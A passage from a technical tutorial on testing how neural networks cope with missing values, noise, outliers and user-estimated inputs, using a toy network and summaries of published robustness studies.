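Filling in the overall mean gives the best prediction only when the function is linear and the inputs are independent. The small network meets neither condition. If we replace its rule with y = x₁ + x₂, which is linear, and leave the correlation at 0.8, the best prediction for x₁ = 1 is 1.80, but filling in the overall mean gives 1.00. Filling in the conditional mean gives 1.80, so with a linear function there is no need to average outputs. If we instead keep the original rule, y = x₁ + x₂², and make the inputs independent, the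 best prediction is 2.00 and filling in the overall mean again gives 1.00.

Even then the prediction can be far from the true value. With y = x₁ + x₂ and independent inputs, a missing x₂ leaves a mean squared error of 1, because no rule can recover x₂'s contribution. Tresp and colleagues warn of this additional variance. "Harmless" therefore means that no other rule would do better on average.

Their own experiments mostly concern gaps in the training data. In one, they trained a network to predict house prices from two inputs, using 28 complete rows and 225 rows with one input missing. Filling the gaps with the mean gave worse predictions than discarding the incomplete rows. All 253 test rows were complete, so the experiment didn't test how well a trained network predicts when inputs are missing.

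### Why random deletion can flatter a network

The small network passes the test from the first section if its mean squared error rises by no more than 0.5 when x₂ is missing in 15.9 per cent of cases. Here is the rise for each combination of fill-in rule and missingness mechanism.

| When x₂ is missing | Fill in the overall mean | Fill in the conditional mean | Average the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
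| By chance | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| When x₁ is above 1 | 1.21 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| When x₂ is above 1 | 1.44 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

All three rules pass when values are deleted at random. The overall mean fails when deletion depends on x₁, and both the overall mean and the conditional mean fail when it depends on x₂ itself. All nine tests use the same network and the same number of missing values.

Averaging the outputs passes every time, but its error more than doubles. In the second row the formula remains correct, and the error rises because inputs are missing in harder cases, where x₁ is larger and the possible values of x₂² therefore vary more. Random deletion mostly removes inputs from easier cases.

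The formula is wrong for the last row because it assumes that x₂ has its usual distribution among cases with x₁ = 1. If x₂ goes missing only when it is above 1, a missing value is evidence that x₂ is high, and the best prediction for x₁ = 1 is about 3.10 instead of 2.00. To calculate this, a tester must know why the value is missing, and a tester can't learn that from the known inputs alone.

*Robust Estimation of Breast Cancer Incidence Risk* uses American screening records in which about 20 per cent of the values were missing because women gave incomplete answers or withheld them. Some women may have skipped a question by accident, while others may have withheld an answer because of what it was. Deleting answers at random does not reproduce the second kind of gap.

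Random deletion also tends to scatter the missing values, so the remaining inputs can substitute for them. With the outputs averaged as the formula requires, the small network has a mean squared error of 0.36 when x₁ is deleted from every case and 1.18 when x₂ is deleted. Deleting both raises the error to 3.00, nearly twice the sum of the two separate errors, because neither input is left to provide information about the other.

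The gesture test has this weakness. If one finger hides another from the camera, both coordinates of the hidden fingertip are likely to be missing. When a tester deletes four of the ten coordinates at random, fewer than one fingertip loses both on average. Hiding two fingertips also removes four coordinates, but it leaves no coordinates for either fingertip, so that case would probably be harder for the network.

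### Mammograms with missing findings

Markey, Tourassi and colleagues (2006) applied the same design to a medical problem in *Impact of missing data in evaluating artificial neural networks*. They trained networks on complete records to predict whether a breast lesion was malignant or benign, then tested them on records with missing entries. The inputs were the terms radiologists use to describe a mammogram, such as those for the shape of a mass. Ayer, Chen and Burnside (2013) report the details of this study in *Artificial Neural Networks in Mammography Interpretation and Diagnostic Decision Making*.

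The tests covered four levels of missing data, at 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. For a standard backpropagation network, Markey and colleagues compared three ways to fill the gaps:

- zero
- the mean from the training set
- multiple imputation, in which a statistical model draws several plausible values for each gap

They scored the networks by the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen malignant case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

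The network scored 0.94 on complete records and 0.84 when 10 per cent of the values were missing and replaced with zeros. At the lower score, it ranked about 16 of every 100 pairs wrongly, up from 6. Filling the gaps with the mean or by multiple imputation worked better than using zeros. With imputation, the networks kept what Ayer and colleagues call reasonable performance until about 30 per cent of the values were missing.

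A hospital would have to decide for itself how large a drop in performance it could accept, because "reasonable" doesn't set a threshold. But the result for zeros is useful even without one. Filling in a missing tenth of the data with zeros lowered the network's performance by 0.10, and a better fill-in rule made the drop smaller without any change to the weights.

Markey and colleagues also tested a constraint satisfaction network, which links all the findings and the diagnosis to one another. The known findings determine the values of the missing ones while the network settles on an answer, so it needs no separate step to fill them in. Its results were similar to those of the standard network.

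In an earlier study, *Validation of a constraint satisfaction neural network for breast cancer diagnosis*, Tourassi, Lo and Markey (2003) built such a network from the data of 500 patients and tested it on 1,030 new ones, some of whose records were already incomplete. The area under the ROC curve was 0.84 for patients with complete findings and 0.80 for those with missing clinical findings.

This study used records in which findings were really missing, whereas deletion tests remove known values. However, its two groups consisted of different patients, and those with missing findings may have been harder to diagnose for some other reason. Deleting values from complete records avoids this problem, because the same patients can be tested with and without the values. The difference of 0.04 is also hardly larger than the statistical uncertainty of the two figures.

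### The TabTransformer tests of 2020

Later researchers ran similar tests on new kinds of network. Huang, Khetan and colleagues (2020), in *TabTransformer*, introduced a network for tables whose columns hold categories, such as occupation or marital status. The network learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each category. Further layers, called transformer layers, then adjust each embedding based on the other columns. "Single" may therefore lead to different numbers for a student and a pensioner.

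Huang and colleagues compared this network with a version without the transformer layers. They trained both and then corrupted only the test rows, in two ways.

In the first test, they replaced some of the categories with random ones from the same column. In the second, they deleted categories and filled each gap with the average of all the embeddings in that column. This is the counterpart of filling in the mean in a numerical column, but the average embedding may not correspond to any category. The network had a special embedding for blanks, but the training data had too few gaps for the network to learn it.

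In both tests, the network with transformer layers lost less of its score as the number of spoiled values grew. The difference was clearest on the Blastchar data set. On clean rows the simpler network was slightly ahead, with an area under the ROC curve of 83.9 per cent against 83.5, but with many random replacements it fell well behind. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the transformer layers use the correct columns to make up for the spoiled one, but the tests don't examine this directly.

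The evidence is narrow. The tests covered three of the paper's fifteen data sets, left all numerical inputs intact, and corrupted values only at random. They compared TabTransformer only with the simpler network, although gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the answers of many small decision trees, had matched it on clean data. The replacement test also changed fewer values than its nominal rate, because a random category is sometimes the original one. In a column with two equally likely values, about half of the replacements would change nothing.

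### Tests of 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have built networks that can work on a new table without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025) describes a prominent example, TabPFN. Its developers trained it once, on millions of artificial tables. A user then gives it rows with known answers together with the new rows, and it predicts the missing answers in a single pass. According to the paper, it outperforms all previous methods by a wide margin on tables with up to 10,000 rows.

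This kind of network has fixed weights and takes the rows with known answers as part of its input. A tester can therefore delete values from the new rows, from the rows with known answers, or from both, and the three tests can give different results.

The *TabPFN-2.5 Model Report*, by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, states that the second version handles missing values and outliers. *From rows to yields*, a study of crop forecasts, says TabPFN's creators showed that it is robust to outliers and to missing categorical inputs. But "handles missing values" may mean only that the software runs when values are blank, and it doesn't specify how much performance could drop.

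*Data Language Models* (2026) measures that drop for several systems on 15 public data sets. The researchers left the training rows complete and deleted values at random from the test rows, at six rates up to 70 per cent. XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.9241 on complete rows. The area fell to 0.6421 when 70 per cent of the values were missing and replaced with column means. The paper's own system, Schema-1, accepts missing values as input and did better with 70 per cent missing than any competitor did with 50 per cent missing.

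The researchers were testing their own product, so an independent replication would be useful. They also filled in XGBoost's missing inputs with column means, and another fill-in rule might have improved its result. In the gesture test, changing the fill-in rule improved the result by more than 30 points.

*Data Language Models* used only random deletion in its prediction test and covered the other mechanisms in a separate test of imputation. Other recent benchmarks also test imputation under many mechanisms. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) presents MissBench, which hides values in 42 complete data sets using 11 patterns and measures how close each method's estimates are to the hidden values. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026) tests imputation under 12 combinations of mechanism and missing rate, and evaluates prediction separately.

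A good score for imputation doesn't guarantee a good prediction. In the small network with x₁ = 1, the estimate of x₂ with the lowest mean squared error is 0.8, with an error of 0.36. Filling in 1 instead raises the error to 0.40, but the network then returns 2.00, which is the best prediction, while with 0.8 it returns 1.64. A benchmark that scores only the filled-in values would rank 0.8 above 1, so a tester who cares about the output has to score the network's predictions.

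Two other 2025 papers test predictions when the training rows also have gaps. *MIRRAMS* (2025) sets the missing rates separately for training and test rows, and includes cases where whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. It reports that its training method copes better than its competitors, including TabTransformer, when the missing-data patterns differ between training and testing. *TIME* (2025) combines medical images with tables that had real gaps. Models that used the incomplete tables directly generally scored higher than models trained on tables with medians filled in. On the COVID-19 data, the best accuracies were 90.24 and 89.76 per cent respectively, but those two models also used different networks for the table, so the difference can't be attributed to the fill-in rule alone. Every COVID-19 record had at least one gap, so there was no complete test set for measuring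 how much missing data reduced performance.

The prediction tests in this section compare as follows.

| Test | Gaps in the test rows | Gaps in the training rows |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and Tresp | Random deletion | None |
| Markey and colleagues | 10 to 40 per cent of values | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Random deletion of categories | None added |
| *Data Language Models* | Random deletion, up to 70 per cent | None |
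| *MIRRAMS* | Several mechanisms and rates | Yes, at rates set separately |
| *TIME* | Real gaps | Real gaps |

The last column affects how to interpret a result. A network trained on complete rows has learned nothing from blanks, so its performance drop reflects the lost information and the fill-in rule. Training with gaps, including gaps that a developer makes on purpose, can teach a network what a blank usually implies. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they suspect an illness. A blank there suggests that the patient is healthy, and a network can learn to use that. If the blanks at a second hospital come from a faulty machine, the network will still treat them as a sign of health. This can happen even when both hospitals have the same number of gaps.

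## Testing with noise and outliers

A noisy reading looks like any other number, so it is harder to spot than a blank field. A tester can copy real gaps from old records but not real noise, because a record holds only the sum of the true value and the error. The tester has to get the size of the error from another source, and the test result depends heavily on the size chosen.

### The procedure for noise

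1. Find the size of the error in each input. Use the instrument maker's stated accuracy or, better, measure the same thing several times and take the standard deviation of the readings.
2. Find the shape of the error. Many errors roughly follow a bell curve, but some grow with the value measured, and rounding to whole numbers never causes an error above 0.5.
3. Add random errors of this size and shape to one input in every case of the clean test set. Leave the other inputs and the right answers alone, and score the unchanged network.
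4. Repeat with fresh random errors until the average score settles.
5. Repeat with smaller and larger errors, and plot the score against the noise level.
6. Do the same for each of the other inputs, then for groups of inputs, and finally for all of them together, giving each input its own error size.

The three bathroom-scale readings in the first section have a standard deviation of about 0.2 kilograms, but three readings are too few for a reliable figure. A tester could instead weigh many people twice and take half the average squared difference between the two readings, which gives the variance of a single reading's error. Repeated weighings on one scale don't show how much scales differ, so if the network will receive readings from many scales, the tester needs to repeat the weighings on several of them.

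The inputs in a clean test set are usually measurements, so they already contain some noise. Adding noise of the same size doubles the variance of the noise, which raises its standard deviation by only about 41 per cent. The test measures the effect of this extra noise.

Here is the mean squared error of the small network, y = x₁ + x₂², averaged over all cases. Without noise it is 0.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise in x₁ only | Noise in x₂ only | Noise in both |
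|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.44 |

At the earlier pass mark of 0.5, the network tolerates noise of up to 0.71 in x₁ but only 0.34 in x₂. A developer who can afford only one better sensor should probably buy it for x₂.

### Why equal noise on every input is rarely realistic

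A date of birth gives a person's age almost exactly, while blood pressure varies from one reading to the next. Adding the same noise to both makes age look less reliable than it is, or blood pressure more reliable. Levene and Harris scaled their noise to each input's natural spread. This removes the effect of units but still assumes that measurement error is the same proportion of the spread for every input.

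A percentage of the average value is a poor measure of noise because it can change with the unit. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) defines the accuracy of a numerical input as 1 minus the average error divided by the average true value. For temperatures that average 20 degrees Celsius, an average error of one degree gives an accuracy of 0.95. In kelvin, the same temperatures average about 293, so the same error gives 0.997.

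Published fault sizes can help when nobody has measured the instrument's own faults, but they vary widely. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites aerospace studies in which constant offsets ranged from 1.2 to 60 per cent of the normal value. It also warns that the same amount of noise on a standardised scale may represent physical faults of different sizes in different kinds of sensor.

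### The error-propagation formula

A short calculation can show which inputs matter most before the tester runs any random draws. Take one case, and let s₁ be the slope of the output with respect to x₁, meaning the change in the output per unit change in x₁ near that case. Small errors e₁ and e₂ then change the output by about

s₁e₁ + s₂e₂

The variance of this sum is the average of its square, if the errors average zero. The square has three terms: s₁²e₁², s₂²e₂² and 2s₁s₂e₁e₂. If the errors are independent, e₁e₂ is positive as much as negative and averages zero. With σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations of the errors, this leaves

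output variance ≈ s₁²σ₁² + s₂²σ₂²

Each additional input adds a term of the same form. This is called the first-order rule because it treats the network as linear near the case.

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, the slope for x₁ is 1 and the slope for x₂ is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A tester who can't see inside the network can measure the slope for x₂ by changing x₂ slightly. The output is 1.6561 at x₂ = 0.81 and 1.6241 at x₂ = 0.79. Dividing the difference of 0.032 by the step of 0.02 gives 1.6. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in x₂ alone should therefore give the output a standard deviation of 1.6 × 0.1 = 0.16.

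The rule leaves out curvature, which shifts the average output. Suppose the error in x₂ is either +0.5 or −0.5, with equal chances. The first raises the output by 1.05 and the second lowers it by 0.55, so the average output is too high by 0.25 even though the average input is right. For small errors in one input, this bias is approximately

bias ≈ ½ × curvature × σ²

where curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. It is 2 for x₂², so the bias is simply σ². For errors that follow a bell curve, the exact output variance in this example is 1.6²σ² + 2σ⁴, which gives the last column below.

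| Standard deviation of the noise in x₂ | Bias of the output | Output spread by the first-order rule | Actual output spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Averaging many outputs does not remove the bias. If someone measures x₂ repeatedly with noise of 0.5, runs the network on each reading and averages the answers, the result approaches 1.89 instead of 1.64. Averaging the readings first and running the network once avoids most of this bias.

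The bias also affects how many random draws a test needs. With noise of 0.1, the average output over 100 draws has a standard error of 0.016, which is larger than the bias of 0.01. With 6,400 draws, the standard error is 0.002, and the bias is clearly visible.

The formulas can fail completely in networks whose units replace negative sums with zero. A unit whose sum is −0.1 outputs 0 and still does if the sum changes slightly, so its slope and curvature are both zero and the formulas predict that noise has no effect. But adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the sum makes the sum positive in 42 per cent of draws and raises the unit's average output to 0.15. The formulas are useful for ranking inputs, but the reported score should come from random draws.

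### Errors that move together, and drift

Sensors often share a power supply, a cable or a room, so one fault can disturb several of them. Windmann and colleagues mention a buoy on which a low battery affected every temperature sensor. If the errors in two inputs have correlation ρ, the product e₁e₂ no longer averages zero, and the first-order rule gains a term:

output variance ≈ s₁²σ₁² + s₂²σ₂² + 2ρs₁s₂σ₁σ₂

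For the small network at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, with noise of 0.1 in both inputs, independent errors give an output spread of about 0.19. Identical errors give 0.26, and exactly opposite errors give 0.06.

When a network averages its inputs, the gap between the effects of shared and independent errors grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a network averages 100 thermometers, each with an error of one degree. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel and the average is wrong by about 0.1 degrees. If the thermometers share the same error, the average is wrong by a full degree, so a test with independent noise would understate the error by a factor of ten. The same test would overstate the error for a network that uses the difference between two thermometers, because a shared error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. To imitate correlated errors, the tester adds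 the same random error to every sensor in a group, then adds a separate, smaller error to each.

Drift is an error that builds up slowly, for example as dirt collects on a sensor. Like a constant bias, it does not average out over neighbouring readings. A sensible test uses the largest drift that could build up between two calibrations and several smaller amounts, in both directions. In the example, the output is wrong by 1.05 when x₂ drifts by +0.5 and by 0.55 when it drifts by −0.5.

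### Outliers

Since bell-curve noise almost never produces gross errors, the tester has to insert them deliberately, and each kind has its own cause.

| Kind of outlier or gross error | True value | Value the network receives | Would a range check notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slipped decimal point | Age 43 | 430 | Yes |
| Wrong unit | 70 kilograms | 154 (pounds) | No |
| Code for "unknown" | Temperature not measured | −9999 | Yes |
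| Code for "unknown" | Age not given | 99 | No |
| Stuck sensor | 21.4 degrees at noon | 18.0, the reading at 6 a.m. | No |
| True rare case | Height 2.20 metres | 2.20 | Only if the range is too narrow |

A sentinel code is a code, such as −9999, that stands for something other than a measurement. Software that doesn't recognise it passes it to the network as a number. In the small network, setting x₂ to −9999 gives an output of almost 100 million.

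Holst's lecture slides, *Aspects of practical application of ANN*, show a few lines of industrial data with several faults. One column normally reads about 12.28, but one row has 1.22823 and another has 122821, with no decimal point. Another column has −999.0 in place of some measurements. Two rows are dated 17 November 1858, which some computer systems use as day zero, so the clock had probably lost its setting. The slides also mention a sensor that should read from 0 to 100 per cent but reads from 0.3 to 100.3. Only readings above 100 reveal this fault.

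To test outliers, the tester inserts one kind of error into one input at a time, then reports how wrong the output typically is in the affected cases and how often such errors occur in service. Neither figure can be worked out from a single average. For example, if one x₂ in every 1,000 has its decimal point one place too far to the right, the small network's mean squared error rises to about 29, nearly 60 times the pass mark, although 999 of every 1,000 answers are still perfect. The share of answers wrong by more than a stated amount is easier to interpret.

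### How a network's units respond to extreme values

Entering 8 instead of 0.8 changes the small network's answer from 1.64 to 65 because squaring has no upper limit. In a real network, the response to such an error depends partly on the function that each unit applies to its sum. Older networks mostly used saturating units, whose output levels off for large sums. A common example is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which always lies between −1 and 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative sums with zero and does not level off for positive sums.

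| Sum that reaches the unit | Output of a tanh unit | Output of a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| −9999 | −1.00 | 0 |

Saturation limits the damage an outlier does to the output but can hide the error. In a tanh unit that receives x₁ + x₂, raising x₁ from −1 to 1 changes the output from −0.20 to 0.95 when x₂ = 0.8. When x₂ is an outlier of 8, the output is 1.00 for both values of x₁, so the correct information in x₁ is lost. If this happens in every unit, the network returns an ordinary-looking answer that no longer depends on its correct inputs. The network also responds to a correct but extreme value of 8 as it would to an erroneous 80.

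A forecast from a ReLU network may be so large that somebody notices the error. An error is usually harder to notice in a classifier's output, because the last step converts the score into a probability. If the small network's output were the score in a standard two-class classifier, the typing error would raise the score from 1.64 to 65 and the probability from 84 per cent to practically 100 per cent, making the network look more certain.

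Many networks also rescale the numbers between layers, which can limit the output even if the units are ReLUs. The tester should therefore enter extreme values and check the output instead of inferring it from the type of unit.

Noise and outliers affect models built on thresholds differently. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) describes a model that adds up simple rules, such as whether a patient's bilirubin, a substance measured in liver tests, is at least 5.94. Mistyping a reading of 7 as 70 doesn't change the result of that rule, but a small error can push a true reading of 6.0 below the threshold. On three data sets, the model's score fell less on average under noise and missing values than the other models' scores did. None of those other models was a neural network, and the more flexible XGBoost scored slightly higher than the rule-based model on clean data.

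### Why range checks must not delete true extremes

The obvious protection against outliers, rejecting values outside a normal range, can delete more correct values than errors. Suppose the software deletes every x₂ above 3 or below −3, and one value in 1,000 has its decimal point one place too far to the right. Among 100,000 values, the check deletes about 76 of these errors and about 270 correct values, so 78 per cent of the values it deletes are correct. It also misses about 24 errors, such as 0.2 entered as 2.

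The answer often matters most for the deleted extremes. If the software replaces them with 0, the x₂² part of the output is too low by 10.8 on average. Moving each value to the edge of the range instead, so that 3.5 becomes 3, reduces this shortfall to 1.8. But the same rule changes the mistyped 8 to 3, and the network returns 10 instead of 1.64.

Unless a value is physically impossible, its size alone can't show whether it is an error, but the other inputs can help. Among cases with x₁ = 1, x₂ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so an entry of 8 is 12 standard deviations above the mean. Among cases with x₁ = 3, the mean is 2.4, so a true x₂ of 3.2 is not unusual, even though it lies outside the range.

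The test set should therefore contain true extremes with known right answers, and the tester should score them separately from the inserted errors, with the range check switched on. A developer who removes all unusual rows while cleaning the test set can't discover that the check harms these cases.

### Experiments that corrupt test values in tables

Budach and colleagues set out a useful design, with errors in the training data only, in the test data only, or in both. They raised the share of corrupted values from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points, and ran each setting five times with new random draws. Their 15 methods included simple neural networks. For missing values they used placeholders outside the normal range, such as −1 for an age, so the experiments also test sentinel codes. They report that missing values caused problems for every type of task.

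Tests of recent neural networks for tabular data are often small. On the Colon data, *GOTabPFN* reports the equivalent of 59 correct answers out of 62 under what it calls strong additive noise, compared with 61 on clean inputs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate test with five noisy or incomplete copies of each case, the predicted class changed at least once for two of the 62 cases. The TabTransformer test with random categories, described in the previous section, is larger but leaves numerical inputs unchanged.

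### Experiments on sensor series

Researchers have tested networks on faulty sensor data more thoroughly. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) studied networks that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity, such as a racing car's sideways speed, from other sensors. They corrupted one sensor at a time with ten kinds of fault, each at 20 levels of severity, which makes 1,200 combinations for a data set with six sensors. They compared four neural networks and two kinds of boosted trees on nine data sets.

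Windmann and colleagues test forecasts on four data sets, using eight kinds of fault. They add faults only to the past readings and leave the future values, which the network has to forecast, unchanged. The two designs differ in the size of their faults, which is measured here in standard deviations of each input.

| | Virtual-sensing benchmark | Forecasting benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors corrupted at once | One | Up to half for most faults |
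| Largest constant offset | 3 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise | 3 | 1 |
| Largest spike | 3, at up to 30 per cent of time steps | 7.5, at one time step per sensor |

"Maximum severity" therefore means different things in the two benchmarks. Neither covers sentinel codes, which can lie thousands of standard deviations away. Both use only upward offsets in their main tests, although downward offsets can have a different effect.

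On average across the nine data sets, ModernTCN was the most accurate network on clean data but had the largest relative increase in error. Its average error with faults was 2.1 times its clean error, compared with 1.3 times for XGBoost. A developer needs the actual errors as well as this ratio, as two of the data sets show. The clean error is the average error with faults divided by the ratio.

| Quantity estimated | Model | Clean error | Average error with faults | Ratio |
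|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | ModernTCN | 2.4 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Heart rate | XGBoost | 9.5 | 12.4 | 1.3 |
| Tyre temperature | ModernTCN | 2.4 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Tyre temperature | XGBoost | 3.7 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

For heart rate, ModernTCN is the better choice despite its worse ratio, because its average error with a faulty sensor is lower than XGBoost's error with perfect sensors. For tyre temperature, ModernTCN is better on clean data but much worse with faults.

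Averages can also hide a collapse. Brandt and colleagues recorded the lowest severity at which any single fault made a model no better than always predicting the training average. For XGBoost on tyre temperature, this happened at the lowest severity tested, 0.05. The severity scale is misleading for a stuck sensor, because even at 0.05 the benchmark replaces all of that sensor's readings with a constant close to the average, so the model effectively loses the input. The collapse may therefore reflect the loss of a sensor more than sensitivity to small errors.

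Stuck sensors were also the most damaging fault overall, raising the average error by 92 per cent, while the mildest fault raised it by 7 per cent. In the forecasting tests, noise did the most harm for air pollution and wind power, while stuck or missing readings did the most harm for road traffic. On the wind-power data, two models were slightly more accurate than a third on clean inputs, but the third had the lowest error under its worst fault.

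Both studies use simulated faults. Windmann and colleagues say that a developer still has to test a forecaster on faults recorded in the system where it will be used, and that their scores can't be used to certify safety.

### Experiments on images

Image tests follow the same plan, with each pixel as an input. The usual reference is ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs damaged in standard ways at five levels. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text, fell visibly starting at level 3 for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and at level 4 for shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of light. Shot noise grows with brightness, so a test that adds equal noise to dark and bright pixels doesn't reproduce it.

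*SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. A wrong answer at that level is weak evidence about the network, since the picture may no longer contain the information needed to answer correctly. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that the same nominal level may affect models differently.

Larger and newer networks still have this problem. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large image networks with nine common image changes, such as compression and altered brightness, and found that the networks were generally not robust. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests networks that answer questions about pictures, finds that networks with more weights are not always more robust.

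### What the TabPFN noise study tested

In April 2026, Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, reported that TabPFN is highly robust to noise. "Noise" has a different meaning there. The study used artificial two-class data in which two columns determined the answer, and varied four things:

- the total number of columns, from 4 to 512, by adding columns of random numbers
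- the number of columns calculated from the two useful ones, from 1 to 128
- the number of rows with known answers, from 1,500 to 12,000
- the share of those answers that were wrong, from 0 to 35 per cent

The area under the ROC curve, again the measure, stayed high in the main tests. In one repeat with new random data, it was 0.995 with 8 columns and 0.997 with 512. In another, it stayed at 0.999 even with 35 per cent of the known answers wrong. When the classes were less clearly separated, the results were less steady than the paper describes. The score moved between 0.873 and 0.995 as the number of rows changed, with no clear trend. The data generator may have produced easier problems at some sizes and harder ones at others.

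None of these tests introduces an error into a useful value in a new row. Ignoring 510 random columns is valuable, but it doesn't protect the network when a column it relies on contains 430 instead of 43. If only two columns carry information, an error in either could seriously harm the prediction. The columns calculated from the useful ones might offer some protection, but the study did not test that. Hu and Ghelichi leave predictions on a "stressed dataset" to future work. *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a similar network, also uses "noise resilience" for a test with wrong training answers.

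Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, searched for the small changes to new rows that would do the most harm. With these changes, TabPFN's second version recognised only 8.5 per cent of the cases in the attacked class of a credit data set. Random noise would rarely produce such a combination of changes, so this figure doesn't estimate performance with ordinary sensor or typing errors.

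## Testing with values that users estimate

To find the error in a user's estimate, a tester needs a measurement of the same thing. A developer can find the noise in a thermometer by reading it many times, but a homeowner asked ten times for the size of her flat will probably give the same guess each time, and that guess may be 15 square metres too high.

### How people's guesses go wrong

Many user estimates are biased in one direction. In *Validation of self-reported height and weight in a large, nationwide cohort*, Hodge, Shah and colleagues (2020) compared the self-reported height and weight of 2,643 American adults with measurements taken on the same occasion. Both men and women slightly overstated their height and understated their weight.

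The error can also depend on the true value. *Validation of obesity based on self-reported data in Spanish women* reports that the women's own figures underestimated their body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The average underestimate was 0.61 for women of normal weight, 1.17 for overweight women and 2.03 for obese women.

People round, so they may enter "100" for every flat between 95 and 105 square metres. If a form shows "for example, 100 square metres" beside the box, many users may also shift their estimates towards that figure, and these errors won't cancel across cases.

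Some users have a stake in the output. A borrower who knows that a higher income helps her application has a reason to round hers up. This error may appear only once people know what the network is for, so data from before the launch may not contain it.

Abay, Bevis and Barrett (2021) distinguish misreporting from misperception, in which people believe the wrong figure and act on it. The distinction matters when a network predicts people's behaviour. A farmer buys fertiliser according to how large she thinks her field is, so replacing her estimate with a surveyor's measurement could make a forecast of her purchases less accurate.

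### A biased guess and a noisy one

The small network computes y = x₁ + x₂², so the right answer at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8 is 1.64. If users always guess x₂ too high by 0.2, the network receives 1.0 and returns 2.00, which is too high by 0.36. If their guesses are unbiased with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average output is 1.68, too high by only 0.04.

The biased and noisy guesses make a single answer about equally wrong, with root mean square errors of 0.36 for the biased guesses and 0.33 for the noisy ones. But when someone adds up the answers for 100 such cases, the bias makes the total too high by 36, while the noise makes it too high by about 4, give or take 3.

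An overall score can hide a bias in users' guesses. Guesses that are 0.2 too high raise the output for cases with a high x₂ and lower it for most cases with a negative x₂. Across the whole population, the mean squared error is 0.16 and the average shift is 0.04, the same as for unbiased noise of 0.2. To find the bias, a tester has to compare the outputs separately for low, middling and high true values.

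### Classical and Berkson error

Statisticians distinguish two ways in which a recorded value W can differ from the true value X.

In *classical error*, the recorded value W scatters around the true value X, so W = X + error, where the error is unrelated to X. A bathroom scale has roughly this kind of error.

In Berkson error, the true value X scatters around the recorded value W, so X = W + error, where the error is unrelated to W. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of assigning a group's value to each of its members. If a valuation form uses the average flat size in a building for every flat, the true sizes lie above and below that figure.

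Recorded values vary more than true ones under classical error and less under Berkson error, as *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* explains.

Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, consider the possibility that people who know they are unsure of a value take a question about it as a request for their best estimate. Someone who has no idea how large a flat is will then name a typical size, and someone who knows a little will move away from the typical size only as far as that knowledge justifies. Unlike classical measurement error, the error in such an answer is related to the true value and unrelated to the reported one, because large flats are reported as too small and small flats as too large.

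The two kinds of error have opposite effects on the small network. Suppose the error in x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and x₂ still has a variance of 1.

| Error in x₂ | Variance of the recorded values | Average error of the output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1.25 | +0.25 | 1.19 |
| Berkson | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.94 |

The output contains the square of x₂, so recorded values that vary too much make the output too high on average, and values that vary too little make it too low. Adding random noise to measurements, as in the previous section, imitates only the first row. A tester can imitate the second row by multiplying each true x₂ by 0.75 and then adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.43.

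A tester who has both estimates and measurements for the same cases can check whether the errors are Berkson or classical. Under Berkson error, people who report 100 square metres have flats that average 100. Under classical error, people whose flats measure 100 report 100 on average. Real guesses may fit neither description. Pure best estimates would be too low for heavy people and too high for light ones, but the Spanish women of normal weight also gave figures that were too low, so their answers were also biased.

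### The paired test

The best test collects an estimate and a measurement for every case, which the mortgage study and the other early experiments did not do.

1. Recruit people like the future users and give them the real form, with the same wording, units and examples.
2. Record each estimate before the person sees a measurement.
3. Measure the same quantity before it can change.
4. Run the unchanged network on each case twice, once with the estimate and once with the measurement, keeping the other inputs the same.
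5. Compare the two outputs case by case and count how often the decision changes.
6. If the right answers are known, score both runs. The difference is the performance drop caused by estimation.

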